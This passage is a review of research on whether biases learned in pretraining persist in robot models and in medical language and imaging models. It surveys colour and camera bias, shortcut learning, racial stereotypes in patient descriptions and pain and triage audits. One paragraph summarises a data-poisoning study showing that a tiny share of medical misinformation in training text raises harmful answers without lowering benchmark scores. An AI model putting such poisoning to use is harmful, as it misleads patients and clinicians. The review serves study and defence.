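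The trust labels test almost directly for a stereotype, because the models had no information except the label. A planner that rates possible actions, as SayCan does, could use such a judgement to make a robot keep its distance from someone or decline to hand them something. But the models gave only text answers, and no robot acted on them.

Care robots are a harder case because some differences in treatment are correct. In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to imagine being a caregiving robot for a particular kind of person and to describe its manner, its duties and a typical scene. Korpan used 138 labels, from "Bangladeshi person" to "person with dementia", and generated one description with no label. Descriptions for disabled people were less positive, with a sentiment score of 0.125, compared with 0.153 for both the age labels and the race and nationality labels. Sentences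 averaged just under 17 words for age and disability labels and nearly 19 for race and nationality labels.

It is hard to tell how much of this is prejudice. A robot that looks after someone with dementia should probably use short sentences, and a description that mentions pain or falls will score as less positive even if the care is excellent. A more informative result is that the description without a label most resembled those for older and disabled people. ChatGPT-4o seems to associate needing care with these groups. That association may well come from its training text, though it is also roughly accurate.

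A model's tone is also a poor guide to its actions. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, argues that a model can speak about two groups in the same way and still treat them differently when it acts, because the step from language to decisions is not simple. Recording a model's decisions is therefore more informative than scoring its descriptions.

*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated delivery robot that had to take a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two personnel officers, whose offices were equally far away. One officer was Tom, 25 and Asian, and the other was Mary, 55 and American. A VLM chose between them using their profiles and a map of each route. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1, all OpenAI models from 2024, kept choosing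 Mary.

To measure the imbalance, the team takes the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's expected workloads in the same situation:

L = log(expected workload of a / expected workload of b)

If the robot shares the work equally, the ratio is 1 and L is 0. If one officer gets 90 documents and the other 10, L is log 9, or about 2.2. L captures a harm that a test of language would miss, since the model's text about Mary may be very respectful even when the robot gives her far more work.

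The team suggests that Mary's age, sex and background made her seem more experienced with sensitive matters. That is plausible, but the two profiles differ in name, sex, age and nationality, so the experiment can't show which detail mattered. A counterfactual audit would have changed one detail at a time. The prompt also gave the second officer, who was Mary, as its sample answer, so the models may have partly copied that answer.

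Two further results suggest that copying is only part of the explanation. Randomly scrambling the names, ages and nationalities before the VLM saw them made the robot share the work more evenly. In a second task, the robot had to decide which of two customers to serve first, knowing only that one complained more often. Each model was again consistent, but o1 favoured one customer and the two GPT-4o models favoured the other, so they did not all follow the sample. The split also shows that a fixed preference need not reflect a stereotype shared by all web-trained models.

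### Does a robot prefer red because of the web?

These planning studies used general models, so their results don't show whether an association survives robot training. *RoboView-Bias*, by Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), comes closer to testing this because it includes π0, a VLA and the predecessor of π0.5. However, it tests reactions to colours and camera positions, and no people appear in it.

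The benchmark has 2,127 simulated task instances, all of which involve grasping a small object. It varies the object's colour, using 141 named colours, and the camera's angle, position and distance. It repeats the tests with four starting positions, four shapes and three wordings of the instruction so that results don't depend on one scene. GPT-4o and then human reviewers checked that the object was clearly visible.

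The main measure is the bias coefficient. For one fixed scene c, the team calculates the robot's success rate with each colour, then divides the standard deviation of those rates, σ, by their mean, μ:

CV(c) = σ(c) / (μ(c) + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero when the robot always fails. The bias coefficient is the average of CV(c) over all scenes. If a robot succeeds 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the time with four colours, the mean is 50 percent, the standard deviation is about 22 percentage points and the coefficient is about 45 percent. The coefficient measures unevenness rather than skill, so a robot that fails equally often with every colour scores 0.

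The team compared π0 with two agents that rely on a general VLM. SimpleAgent combines one VLM with a hand-written rule for moving the arm. MOKA adds separate models that find and outline the object the VLM describes.

| Agent in *RoboView-Bias* | Success across colours (%) | Bias coefficient for colour (%) | Bias coefficient for camera position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 54 | 38 | 85 |
| MOKA with GPT-4o | 24 | 135 | 40 |
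| MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max | 23 | 139 | 92 |
| SimpleAgent with Qwen-VL-Max | 48 | 107 | 96 |
| SimpleAgent with GPT-4o | 23 | 137 | 175 |

π0 looks much less sensitive to colour than the others, and it may be even less sensitive than the table suggests. The team ran each instance only five times, so luck alone makes some colours look better. If π0 had exactly the same 54 percent chance of success with every colour, and the runs were independent, chance would still produce a coefficient of about 41 percent. Its measured 38 percent is therefore no evidence of a colour preference. For MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max, the same calculation gives about 82 percent, well below the measured 139.

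Grouping similar colours gives better evidence because it averages over many more runs. Every agent did worse with grey, white and other dull colours, and generally better with strong ones such as red. Liu, Liang and colleagues conclude that the agents probably inherited this preference from their underlying vision models.

For π0, the experiment can't separate that explanation from others. The developers of π0 started with PaliGemma, a web-trained VLM, and trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The benchmark's team then fine-tuned a later public version on 350 scripted demonstrations. They varied the object's position and shape and the wording of the instruction, but not the object's colour. As in the two-weight example, training without variation in colour does nothing to correct an old colour preference, and it can also create a new one. The team gives red as an example of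 the default colour. If the demonstrations mostly showed red objects, π0 would do better with red regardless of what it had learned from the web.

MOKA and SimpleAgent had no such demonstrations, so their preference must have another source. Pretraining and visibility are both good candidates. A grey or white block can be hard for a model to separate from its surroundings or its own shadow, even if a person can make it out. Repeating the 350 demonstrations with grey objects would help settle whether π0 inherited its preference from pretraining. If π0 still did better with red objects, inheritance would be much more likely.

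Part of MOKA's bias came from a mismatch between its two models. The VLM called the same object a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block" in different runs, and the model that located the object often understood colours differently. In 18 percent of cases, the second model was clearly more confident when the team replaced the VLM's colour word with a similar one. When the team had a VLM rewrite vague instructions to name the object's distinguishing features, MOKA's bias coefficient fell by 54.5 percent, a larger improvement than in the other two agents. Both of MOKA's models may have learned sensible colour words from the web and still fail together, in which case it would be misleading to say that the system inherited its bias from either one.

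### Shortcuts from robot data

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on something that appeared alongside the right action in training but is irrelevant to the task. Stereotypes from the web can act as shortcuts, but a model can also learn shortcuts from robot data alone.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, by Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), reports that three robot models picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The models were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of recordings from many laboratories. Both tasks were in the training data but came from different laboratories' recordings, and the models apparently selected the task based on how the scene looked.

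The team traces this to the way researchers assemble such pools. Each laboratory records a few tasks in a few rooms with a few camera positions, so the background reveals which laboratory made the recording, and that narrows down the task. For two equally large sets of recordings with no tasks or camera views in common, they derive how strongly view and task go together, on a scale from 0 to 1:

I = 4 / (C + 4)

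C is the total variety of tasks and views within the two sets, measured in bits. If each set has one task and one view, C is 0 and I is 1, so the view predicts the task perfectly and the model could ignore its instructions. If each set has two equally common tasks and two equally common views that vary independently, C is 4 and I falls to 0.5. Variety helps only if tasks and views vary independently. When the team gave every task its own camera view in a simulation, success on new combinations dropped to zero.

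They also produced the fault on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one task filmed from the first camera and another filmed from the second. When they asked for the second task while using the first camera, the robot tended to do the first task instead, and it completed the requested one in only 20 percent of trials. After they added recordings of a third object from both cameras, the shortcut disappeared and success rose to 75 percent.

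This is strong evidence that the specialist data caused the fault, because the base model was the same both times and only that data changed. Web pretraining was not necessary for the fault. In simulation, a small vision-only model trained from scratch learned similar shortcuts.

Pretraining might still make shortcuts worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, argue that a VLM learns to describe pictures, so it keeps details of background and lighting that are useless for moving an arm, and the model can then learn to rely on them during robot training. In a simulated test that swapped the camera views between tasks, their basic VLA never completed the requested task. It often did the task originally paired with the view instead, with a shortcut score of 0.73 on a scale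 from 0 to 1. Training it to predict task features that stay the same across views reduced the score to 0.05. But they did not compare VLAs with and without a pretrained VLM, so their argument about pretraining is untested.

Further training does not necessarily remove a shortcut. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (November 2026), Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues compared two versions of π0.5 on a two-armed robot that packed groceries. One version had learned from ordinary demonstrations, and the other from recordings in which one person carried on with the task while another kept disturbing the scene, for instance by taking an item back out of the box.

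When the instruction was to pack a stuffed yak, the version trained on ordinary demonstrations packed a bag of chips in 11 of 20 trials. The team then let both versions practise the task until each had 20 successes, and trained each on its own successes mixed with older demonstrations. After practice, the ordinary version still completed only 20 percent of its full packing tasks. When told to pack hand soap, it knocked over or dropped the bottle in 12 of 20 trials, and in 6 of those it went on to pack a packet of gum. The other version packed an item nobody had asked for in 3 of 20 trials before practice and in none afterwards, and its overall success rate rose from 60 to 85 percent.

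Learning from successes may explain why the fault persisted. A robot that reaches for the right item for the wrong reason still counts as successful, so practice can reinforce the habit. But the yak and soap tests involve different items, so they show the same kind of mistake before and after practice, but not necessarily the same association. Kshitiz and colleagues support their reading with maps of the model's attention, which was diffuse or focused on the wrong place when the model processed the item's name. They do not identify the misleading cue or trace it to the web.

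Both versions started from the same π0.5 weights, so their different training recordings must account for most of the gap between them. A preference for chip bags could still have come from π0.5's earlier training, if the recordings with disturbances overwrote it and the ordinary demonstrations did not. Testing the original π0.5 on the same items would have helped show whether the preference existed before fine-tuning.

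### Ranking the evidence for inheritance

To show that a specialist robot model inherited an association from pretraining, a study needs an association that the robot data could not have taught and a model that still acts on it after robot training. The study by Hundt and colleagues comes closest to meeting both conditions, although CLIP did not change during that training. The planning studies provide the next strongest evidence. Among them, the trust labels of Azeem and colleagues are stronger evidence than the delivery choices, which have too many possible explanations, and than Korpan's descriptions. Robot data can't explain any of these results, but developers also train general models to follow instructions and behave politely, so the source might be a later stage than pretraining.

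*RoboView-Bias* tests a real VLA but ranks lower as evidence of inheritance, because the preference it attributes to the web could have come from its demonstrations. The shortcut experiments rank last, though some are the best-controlled studies in the group, because they mainly show that specialist data can cause a fault that looks inherited.

The models in most of these studies are also old by the standards of the field. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that robot models have been improving about ten times faster since June 2026. Newer models may well handle grey blocks and unfamiliar camera angles better. But greater skill would not by itself remove a stereotype, and a robot that reliably reaches the person it has selected could act on a stereotype more consistently.

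Nobody seems to have checked. Searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found no demographic audit of a fine-tuned VLA, either near people or with pictures of them, although one may exist elsewhere. Researchers do audit the VLMs that developers turn into VLAs. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested five VLMs for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone, and the least biased scored 98 on a scale where 0 means no bias. *FairLens* (2026) tests VLMs for fairness in high-stakes decisions. Neither paper tests whether a VLM's biases persist after robot training, for example whether a robot arm asked to hand the clipboard to the doctor still reaches for the man.

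## Which associations from pretraining show up in medical language models?

Researchers have tested language models for bias far more often in medicine than in robotics. But most of the medical studies tested general models on medical tasks, so they show what a medical model could inherit, not necessarily what it does. Only a few compare a medical model with the general model it was built from. In the cleanest of these, medical training made the model much less sensitive to a patient's background.

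### Counting diseases and groups in the Pile

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to trace medical associations to pretraining text, though the models it used are now old. The team studied the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that outsiders can search. Two families of open models, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on the Pile, so the team could compare their output directly with their training text.

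Two doctors on the team first drew up search terms for 89 diseases, six racial and ethnic groups and three gender categories. A program then counted how often a disease term appeared within 250 tokens of a group term. Terms for white people had the highest count of any racial or ethnic group for 87 of the 89 diseases. These counts are rough, because the program did not distinguish "white" describing a patient from "white" in "white blood cell". A tool that could make that distinction would have taken too long to run on so much text.

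To rank the groups by model output, the team next wrote ten sentence templates, such as one stating that patients with a certain disease are usually Black in America, and filled in each combination of disease and group. For each disease, they ranked the groups by the average score the model gave their sentences, from highest to lowest. Finally, they ranked the groups by how common each disease really is among them in the United States. They could do this for only 15 diseases, because the statistics for the rest were missing or inconsistent.

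To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of groups and checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a disease is most common in group A, then B, then C, and a model ranks them A, C, B. The rankings agree about A and B and about A and C, but disagree about B and C, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0.

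For Pythia and Mamba, the rank correlation (τ) between model output and real prevalence was close to zero at every model size. The output usually matched the Pile's counts better than it matched real prevalence, especially for gender. Inheriting associations from the Pile would produce this pattern. But for race, the output matched the counts poorly. Both the models and the counts ranked Pacific Islanders last, but the models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while the counts ranked Indigenous people second from last for 86 of 89 diseases. The models also did not follow the counts more closely for diseases that the Pile mentions often.

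Chen and colleagues report that the text and the models agree, but their detailed results support this mainly for gender. The poor match for race doesn't rule out the pretraining data as the source of the models' associations, since Pythia and Mamba had no other training. It suggests that counting nearby words is too crude a way to predict what a model learns. A statement that a disease is rare in a group adds as much to the count as a statement that it is common.

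The team also tested popular open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families in four languages. None had a τ above 0.35 with real US prevalence, and the median was slightly below zero. With only two sexes to rank, each disease scores either 1 or −1, so an average of 0.33 over 15 diseases would mean that a model ordered the sexes correctly for ten diseases and incorrectly for five.

Some of these models shared a base, so the team could measure what later training had changed. They looked at alignment, which trains a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and at continued pretraining on medical text. In the largest Llama 2 family, two alignment methods hardly changed the order of the racial groups, with an average τ of at least 0.8 between the base model's rankings and the aligned model's. A third method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, changed the order more,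 and so did the medical pretraining that produced Meditron. Neither brought the rankings closer to real prevalence. For medical pretraining, this may be because medical papers mention ethnic groups for many reasons besides how common a disease is.

Alignment also had mixed effects. In English sentences, every aligned version of the large Llama 2 model favoured women more and Black people less than the base model did. Such changes were mostly limited to the language of the alignment data. The Llama and Mistral models tended to favour women in Chinese and men in French, whatever their later training. Chen and colleagues suspect that the mix of pretraining data matters more than anything done afterwards. The test only scores general statements about who gets a disease, so these results don't show how a model would treat a patient.

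### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for racial associations inside two general Gemma 2 models as they processed real patients' hospital discharge summaries. They used sparse autoencoders to split the models' activations into features, then trained a linear probe to predict from those features whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race.

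The feature that best predicted a patient's race in each model responded to phrases such as "African American". If one Black and one white patient were picked at random, this feature alone would identify the Black patient 63 percent of the time in the 2-billion-parameter model and 72 percent of the time in the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 50 percent by guessing. In the smaller model, it also responded to premature labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients. But it responded to "cocaine", "incarceration", gunshot wounds and a fight with the police as well.

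The feature probably dates from pretraining, because researchers built the autoencoders from the pretrained models, before instruction training. Another feature, publicly labeled as vehicle maintenance and repairs, responded to heart valve replacements in the discharge summaries. It shows how a model can reuse what it learned from the web when it processes clinical notes.

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the race feature affects decisions by artificially strengthening it while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays. The models had to name the patient's race, judge whether the patient might become belligerent, and explain why. The share of "yes" answers to the belligerence question rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger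 one.

None of the explanations mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model found no sign of risk in the original note. With the feature strengthened, it labelled the patient African American and predicted belligerence, citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor checking this explanation for prejudice would find nothing wrong.

The researchers tried a range of strengths for the feature, taking into account how many "yes" answers each produced and how fluent the text remained. The increases of 0.51 and 0.80 show that the feature can cause a prejudiced judgement. They don't measure how biased the models normally are, because the feature may be much less active in ordinary use.

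The researchers next switched the feature off, with mixed results. In a simple test, the models invented patients with a given condition. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88 percent were Black. Switching the feature off reduced this to 46 percent, while asking the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64 percent. For uterine fibroids, the larger model's share of Black patients fell from 99 percent to 73 percent with the feature off, and to 84 percent when the model was asked to avoid stereotypes.

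The results were different on more realistic tasks. The researchers took real notes and written pain cases, changed only the patient's stated race, and asked about the risk of a condition or the need for pain relief. The models' scores for "yes" and "no" differed by race in all five tests. Switching off seven or nine race-related features did not change the gap in three tests and narrowed it slightly in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests. In the fifth, about cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected, and the model rated the risk higher for white patients.

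Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, switching off a few features would not remove it, and switching off more might damage the model's medical knowledge. Both models in the study are general-purpose, so the study also doesn't show whether the feature survives medical training. MedGemma would be a natural model to check, because it comes from the next generation of the same family.

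### The typical patient

Language models have continued to invent stereotypical patients across several generations. Zack and colleagues found this in GPT-4 in 2023. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before they answer. For each of 18 conditions, they ran ten prompts 100 times on each model, producing 36,000 short patient descriptions in total. They then compared the share of each racial group in the descriptions with published US figures.

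Black patients were overrepresented by a median of 44 percentage points in o3-mini's cases and 31 in DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 15 in GPT-4's. At least one racial group's share was off by more than 20 points for 14 of the 18 conditions in o3-mini's cases and 16 in DeepSeek-R1's. Reasoning evidently did not fix the problem, and the team thinks it may have worsened it. In a small sample of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 identified a group in which the disease was more prevalent and chose the patient accordingly, without using any numbers.

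This mistake comes from confusing a high rate with a large share. If a group makes up 13 percent of the population and gets a disease twice as often as everyone else, it still accounts for only 23 percent of patients. A model that describes most of the patients as Black is exaggerating a real difference. This is harder to filter out of pretraining data than a falsehood, because the underlying statement is correct and doctors need it.

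The test may overstate the problem. A model asked for one patient with a disease may reasonably pick a typical case, and if it does so 100 times, the 100 cases will look nothing like a sample of real patients. Both models also exaggerated the share of patients from whichever sex has the disease more often, which fits this explanation. Docking and colleagues did not test whether the stereotypes affect diagnosis. The stereotypes could easily do harm in teaching, though, if students learned from AI-written cases in which almost everyone with sarcoidosis was Black.

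### False medical beliefs

Race-based medicine treats race as if it were a biological reason to handle patients differently, often based on claims that research has disproved. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial language models nine questions about such claims, five times each. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that every model repeated some debunked ideas, but that their answers varied from one attempt to the next. Inconsistent answers suggest that a model has learned both the myth and the correction, so testing it only once could miss the myth.

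The models in that study are long out of date, and their developers did not publish the pretraining data, so nobody can trace the myths to particular pages. A controlled experiment provides better evidence that false medical statements in pretraining text reach a model's answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced one in every 100,000 training tokens in the Pile with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the original text. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers.

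That effect is modest, but only a tiny share of the training data was altered. The altered models did as well as the unaltered ones on common benchmarks for medical language models, so a hospital that chose a model by its scores would have no warning. Alber and colleagues had more success comparing the models' statements with a database of known medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. This method caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content.

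The experiment shows that the pretraining text caused the errors, because the two sets of models differed in that text. It does not show whether such errors would survive medical fine-tuning. As in the two-weight example, they would be most likely to survive on topics that the fine-tuning data never mention, such as a rare drug.

### Pain relief

False beliefs about race matter particularly in pain treatment, because pain has no objective measure and doctors depend on judgement. In one experiment described by Young and Matthews, half of the white medical students and junior doctors sampled accepted at least some myths about how Black and white bodies differ, and this group gave lower pain ratings when the patient was Black. Language models could have learned to undertreat Black patients' pain from text by and about doctors.

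Young and Matthews looked for this bias in November 2026. Their larger study covered 17 general models, some with several settings, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models rated a patient's pain and decided whether to give an opioid in 56 cases. The team presented each case with eight identities, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups, and compared the results with those for a white man in the same case. Half of the tests stated the patient's race and sex, and the other half only implied them through names such as Lakisha Washington and Greg Baker, in case models are more careful when a prompt mentions race openly.

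None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. For 50 of the cases, which a clinician wrote for an earlier benchmark called Q-Pain, pain ratings were equal to within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. A few differences were significant when the team analysed a single model's results separately, and these favoured Black patients.

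The results for opioids are less certain. A smaller study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients received strong opioids, which would be serious in a hospital. It did find very large differences between models. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. For an individual patient, the hospital's choice of model could therefore matter much more than any racial bias.

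This result is compatible with the findings of Ahsan and Wallace, who also used Q-Pain but found significant racial differences in both Gemma 2 models. The smaller model leaned towards giving Black patients pain relief and the larger one leaned away from it. Ahsan and Wallace measured the models' internal scores for "yes" and "no", whereas the audit looked at final answers. For the larger model, the average gap between Black and white patients was 0.20 on that internal scale. A shift of that size changes the probability of a "yes" by at most five percentage points, and often by much less, so the audit could easily have missed it.

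Older models showed a clear bias in their answers. Q-Pain found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had little or no alignment. Maslenkova and colleagues also found that their small models pretrained on web text tended to prescribe less for Black patients. Newer base models may no longer learn this association, or alignment may be keeping it out of their answers.

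Repeating the audit on the pretrained versions of the same models would help separate these explanations. Young and Matthews tested models that can already follow instructions, and none had been fine-tuned for medicine.

### Medical models and their bases

Two studies come closer to testing which associations remain after medical training. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) used 958 sets of notes on patients' social lives from a French hospital. They removed every grammatical sign of gender and asked nine models to guess each patient's sex on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain. A model without stereotypes would presumably answer near 4, since the notes mentioned only things like occupation, smoking and marital status.

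The models often guessed whether a person was a man or a woman, mostly following familiar stereotypes. They tended to treat manual workers and people who drank as men, and homemakers as women. Three of the models were large medical models, two built from Llama 3 and one from Qwen2.5. Their guesses leaned the same way as those of the general models in their families, but slightly more strongly. This would fit with the medical models inheriting the associations from their base models, but the comparison is inexact because the Llama 3 medical models were compared with the newer Llama 3.3.

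On a subset of 100 patients, one of the two Llama-based medical models linked occupations to men more strongly than Llama 3.3 did, and the other linked them more weakly. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the medical training data. The task is artificial, since doctors don't need an AI model to guess a patient's sex from their job. Several of the nine people who tried the same task relied on similar stereotypes.

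Emergency triage, in which staff decide how urgently each patient needs care, allows a cleaner comparison, and the evidence there points in the opposite direction. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked open models to assign children one of five urgency levels. They then added one detail, such as the child's race or the family's insurance, and checked whether the level changed. The prompt told the models to ignore such details.

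Adding a demographic detail to 245 example cases in the style of a triage handbook left 96.5 percent of decisions unchanged in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 84.5 percent in the original model and 25 to 90 percent in MedGemma models. The 96.5 percent probably overstates the fine-tuned model's consistency, because the fine-tuning data also contained 245 handbook cases, apparently the same ones. A better test used 352 real cases from a children's hospital, which the researchers seem to have kept out of the training data. The fine-tuned model was still more consistent, with 95.4 percent of decisions unchanged, compared with 80.8 percent for the original.

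The specialist Qwen model is a fine-tuned version of the base one. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe making it from the same Qwen2.5-7B in an earlier paper, *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*. They fine-tuned it on the handbook cases and about 117,000 summaries of real visits, each with the urgency level a nurse had chosen. Its rate of disagreement with the nurses fell from 51.7 to 25.9 percent. The base model's associations should come from pretraining, because it did not have the instruction training that complicates most other studies.

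The table shows how often selected details made the two models rate the hospital cases as less or more urgent.

| Detail added to the case | Base: less urgent (%) | Base: more urgent (%) | Fine-tuned: less urgent (%) | Fine-tuned: more urgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Black | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Speaks English | 14.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
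| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Low-income area | 3.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Arrived on a weekday in the daytime | 16.5 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 0.9 |

The base model shows no clear racial stereotype here. Adding "Black" changed 19.0 percent of its decisions and adding "White" changed 15.9 percent, and the changes were split between more and less urgent in nearly the same proportions. Mentioning that the patient arrived on a weekday changed 19.9 percent. Much of the model's sensitivity to race therefore seems to be sensitivity to any extra text. The base model also never learned to follow instructions, so it may ignore a request to disregard something.

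The model's associations with money, housing and language are much clearer. The base model tended to rate children as less urgent if they had stable housing or lived in a wealthy area, and as more urgent if they were homeless or needed an interpreter. After fine-tuning, the language difference almost disappeared, while the income and housing differences shrank a great deal but kept the same direction. These remaining differences look like associations inherited from pretraining that fine-tuning weakened but didn't remove. But the model might also have learned a similar pattern from the nurses' decisions, since nurses may treat poorer children more cautiously.

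The improvement is larger than the two-weight example would suggest. The main fields in the training records covered age, symptoms, vital signs and medical history, but not race or insurance, so training could do little to correct associations with those two details directly. It may have weakened them indirectly, because features in a large network share weights. Or the model may have learned to give symptoms so much more importance that the old associations now rarely change the result. In that case they could still affect borderline patients, and comparing the models' scores for each level would reveal more than counting changed decisions.

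The model still responded to new information after fine-tuning. Adding that a child was having a seizure led the fine-tuned model to raise the urgency in every case, compared with 85.8 percent for the base model. Adding severe pain led it to do so in 89.8 percent of cases, compared with 63.9 percent for the base model.

A counterfactual audit needs an accuracy test alongside it because a model can look fair by giving nearly everyone the same answer. When the team added demographic details to the hospital cases, 89.5 percent of the decisions from MedLLaMA2-7B, another medical model, stayed the same. But in the earlier paper, its ratings differed from the nurses' on 82.9 percent of cases, nearly always because it rated the child as too urgent.

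The Qwen result comes from one hospital and one narrow task with plenty of training data. It does not hold for medical fine-tuning in general, since such fine-tuning made another model, Qwen3-8B, less fair. MedGemma's poor results are also inconclusive. In the hospital cases, adding a demographic detail changed the urgency rating given by the text-only 27-billion-parameter version by more than one level 54.9 percent of the time. Changes that large and frequent look more like general trouble with the added text than a particular prejudice. Aljohani and colleagues did not test the Gemma 3 models from which Google made MedGemma, so it is unclear whether MedGemma inherited this instability or acquired it in medical training. Running the same 352 cases through Gemma 3 would show which.

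## What do medical imaging models inherit from their pretraining images?

Medical imaging models can inherit unwanted content from the ordinary web pictures and hospital archives they learn from before being trained for a particular diagnosis. The evidence for inheritance is clearest for age. A model pretrained on few images of young patients can remain worse at diagnosing them after fine-tuning. The evidence on race and sex is mixed, and some of the gaps between groups in chest X-ray models appear even without pretraining.

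### Twin retinal models

The cleanest test compares models that differ only in their pretraining images. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model on 904,170 photographs of the retina from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and another, in the same way, on the same number from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. They then trained both models on the same labelled images for each task.

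The two collections differ in age, ethnicity, cameras and disease rates. The average age was 69 in London and 47 in Shanghai. People under 40 made up 1.5 percent of the London photographs and 27.9 percent of the Shanghai ones, while people over 70 made up 51.8 percent in London and 3.6 percent in Shanghai. The London patients were ethnically mixed, and the Shanghai participants were all Chinese.

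These differences had little effect on overall accuracy. The team measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On tasks with Shanghai patients, the two models did not differ significantly in any of 12 comparisons. On tasks with London patients, the London model was better in three of 12 comparisons, and all three involved predicting strokes from the retina. On six public datasets, the models performed similarly in 18 of 24 comparisons. The team suspects that stroke prediction benefits from local data because it depends on subtle changes in blood vessels.

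The results varied more by age. On London images, the Shanghai model did better than its twin for patients under 40 and worse for those over 70, in line with the ages in each model's pretraining images. In one test for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, its AUROC was 0.073 higher than its twin's in the younger group and 0.047 lower in the older group. The pattern appeared whether the team retrained the whole network or trained only a simple classifier on frozen features. Pretraining therefore had an effect that clean fine-tuning did not remove, as in the experiments with yellow squares on dog pictures.

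Sex and ethnicity showed no such pattern. The Shanghai model was pretrained only on images from Chinese people, but in one test for retinal swelling it scored 0.111 higher than the London model among white patients. A likely reason is that retinas change visibly with age. When Zhou and colleagues compared otherwise similar patients, blood vessel measurements differed between age groups, but not between ethnic groups and hardly between the sexes. A skewed archive may do little harm if images from the different groups look alike.

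To test the role of age, the team replaced a third of the London photographs with 300,000 synthetic images of young eyes and pretrained another model. The new model detected retinopathy significantly better in young patients and did about as well overall. However, the image generator was trained on Shanghai photographs, so the synthetic images may also have reflected Shanghai's cameras and population. The twin comparison shows that pretraining caused the age gap, but the two archives differ in so many ways that age is only the most likely reason.

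### Everyday photographs or X-rays

The retinal study compares two medical archives. The older *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) compares medical archives with everyday photographs. Its four most comparable models share one architecture, but two were pretrained on ImageNet and two on chest X-rays. The team fine-tuned every layer of each model on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays whose patients are 78 percent white, 15 percent Asian and 7 percent Black.

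The models pretrained on X-rays were more accurate overall but less fair. They did relatively well on white and Asian patients, while those pretrained on photographs did relatively well on Black patients. That makes sense if the skew comes from the medical archives, because everyday photographs contain no information about which patients' lungs are typical.

Khan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of patients from each racial group. This narrowed the gaps, but the models pretrained on photographs were still fairer in most comparisons. They attribute the remaining difference to pretraining.

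The differences are small, though. When the team pooled predictions from the models pretrained on photographs, AUROC differed by 0.78 points between the sexes and 2.94 between racial groups, on a scale of 100. For the models pretrained on X-rays, the gaps were 1.39 and 3.12. The racial gap was only 0.18 points wider with medical pretraining, which could easily be chance. Adding a second X-ray archive to one model's pretraining slightly narrowed both gaps, so medical images do not always make a model less fair.

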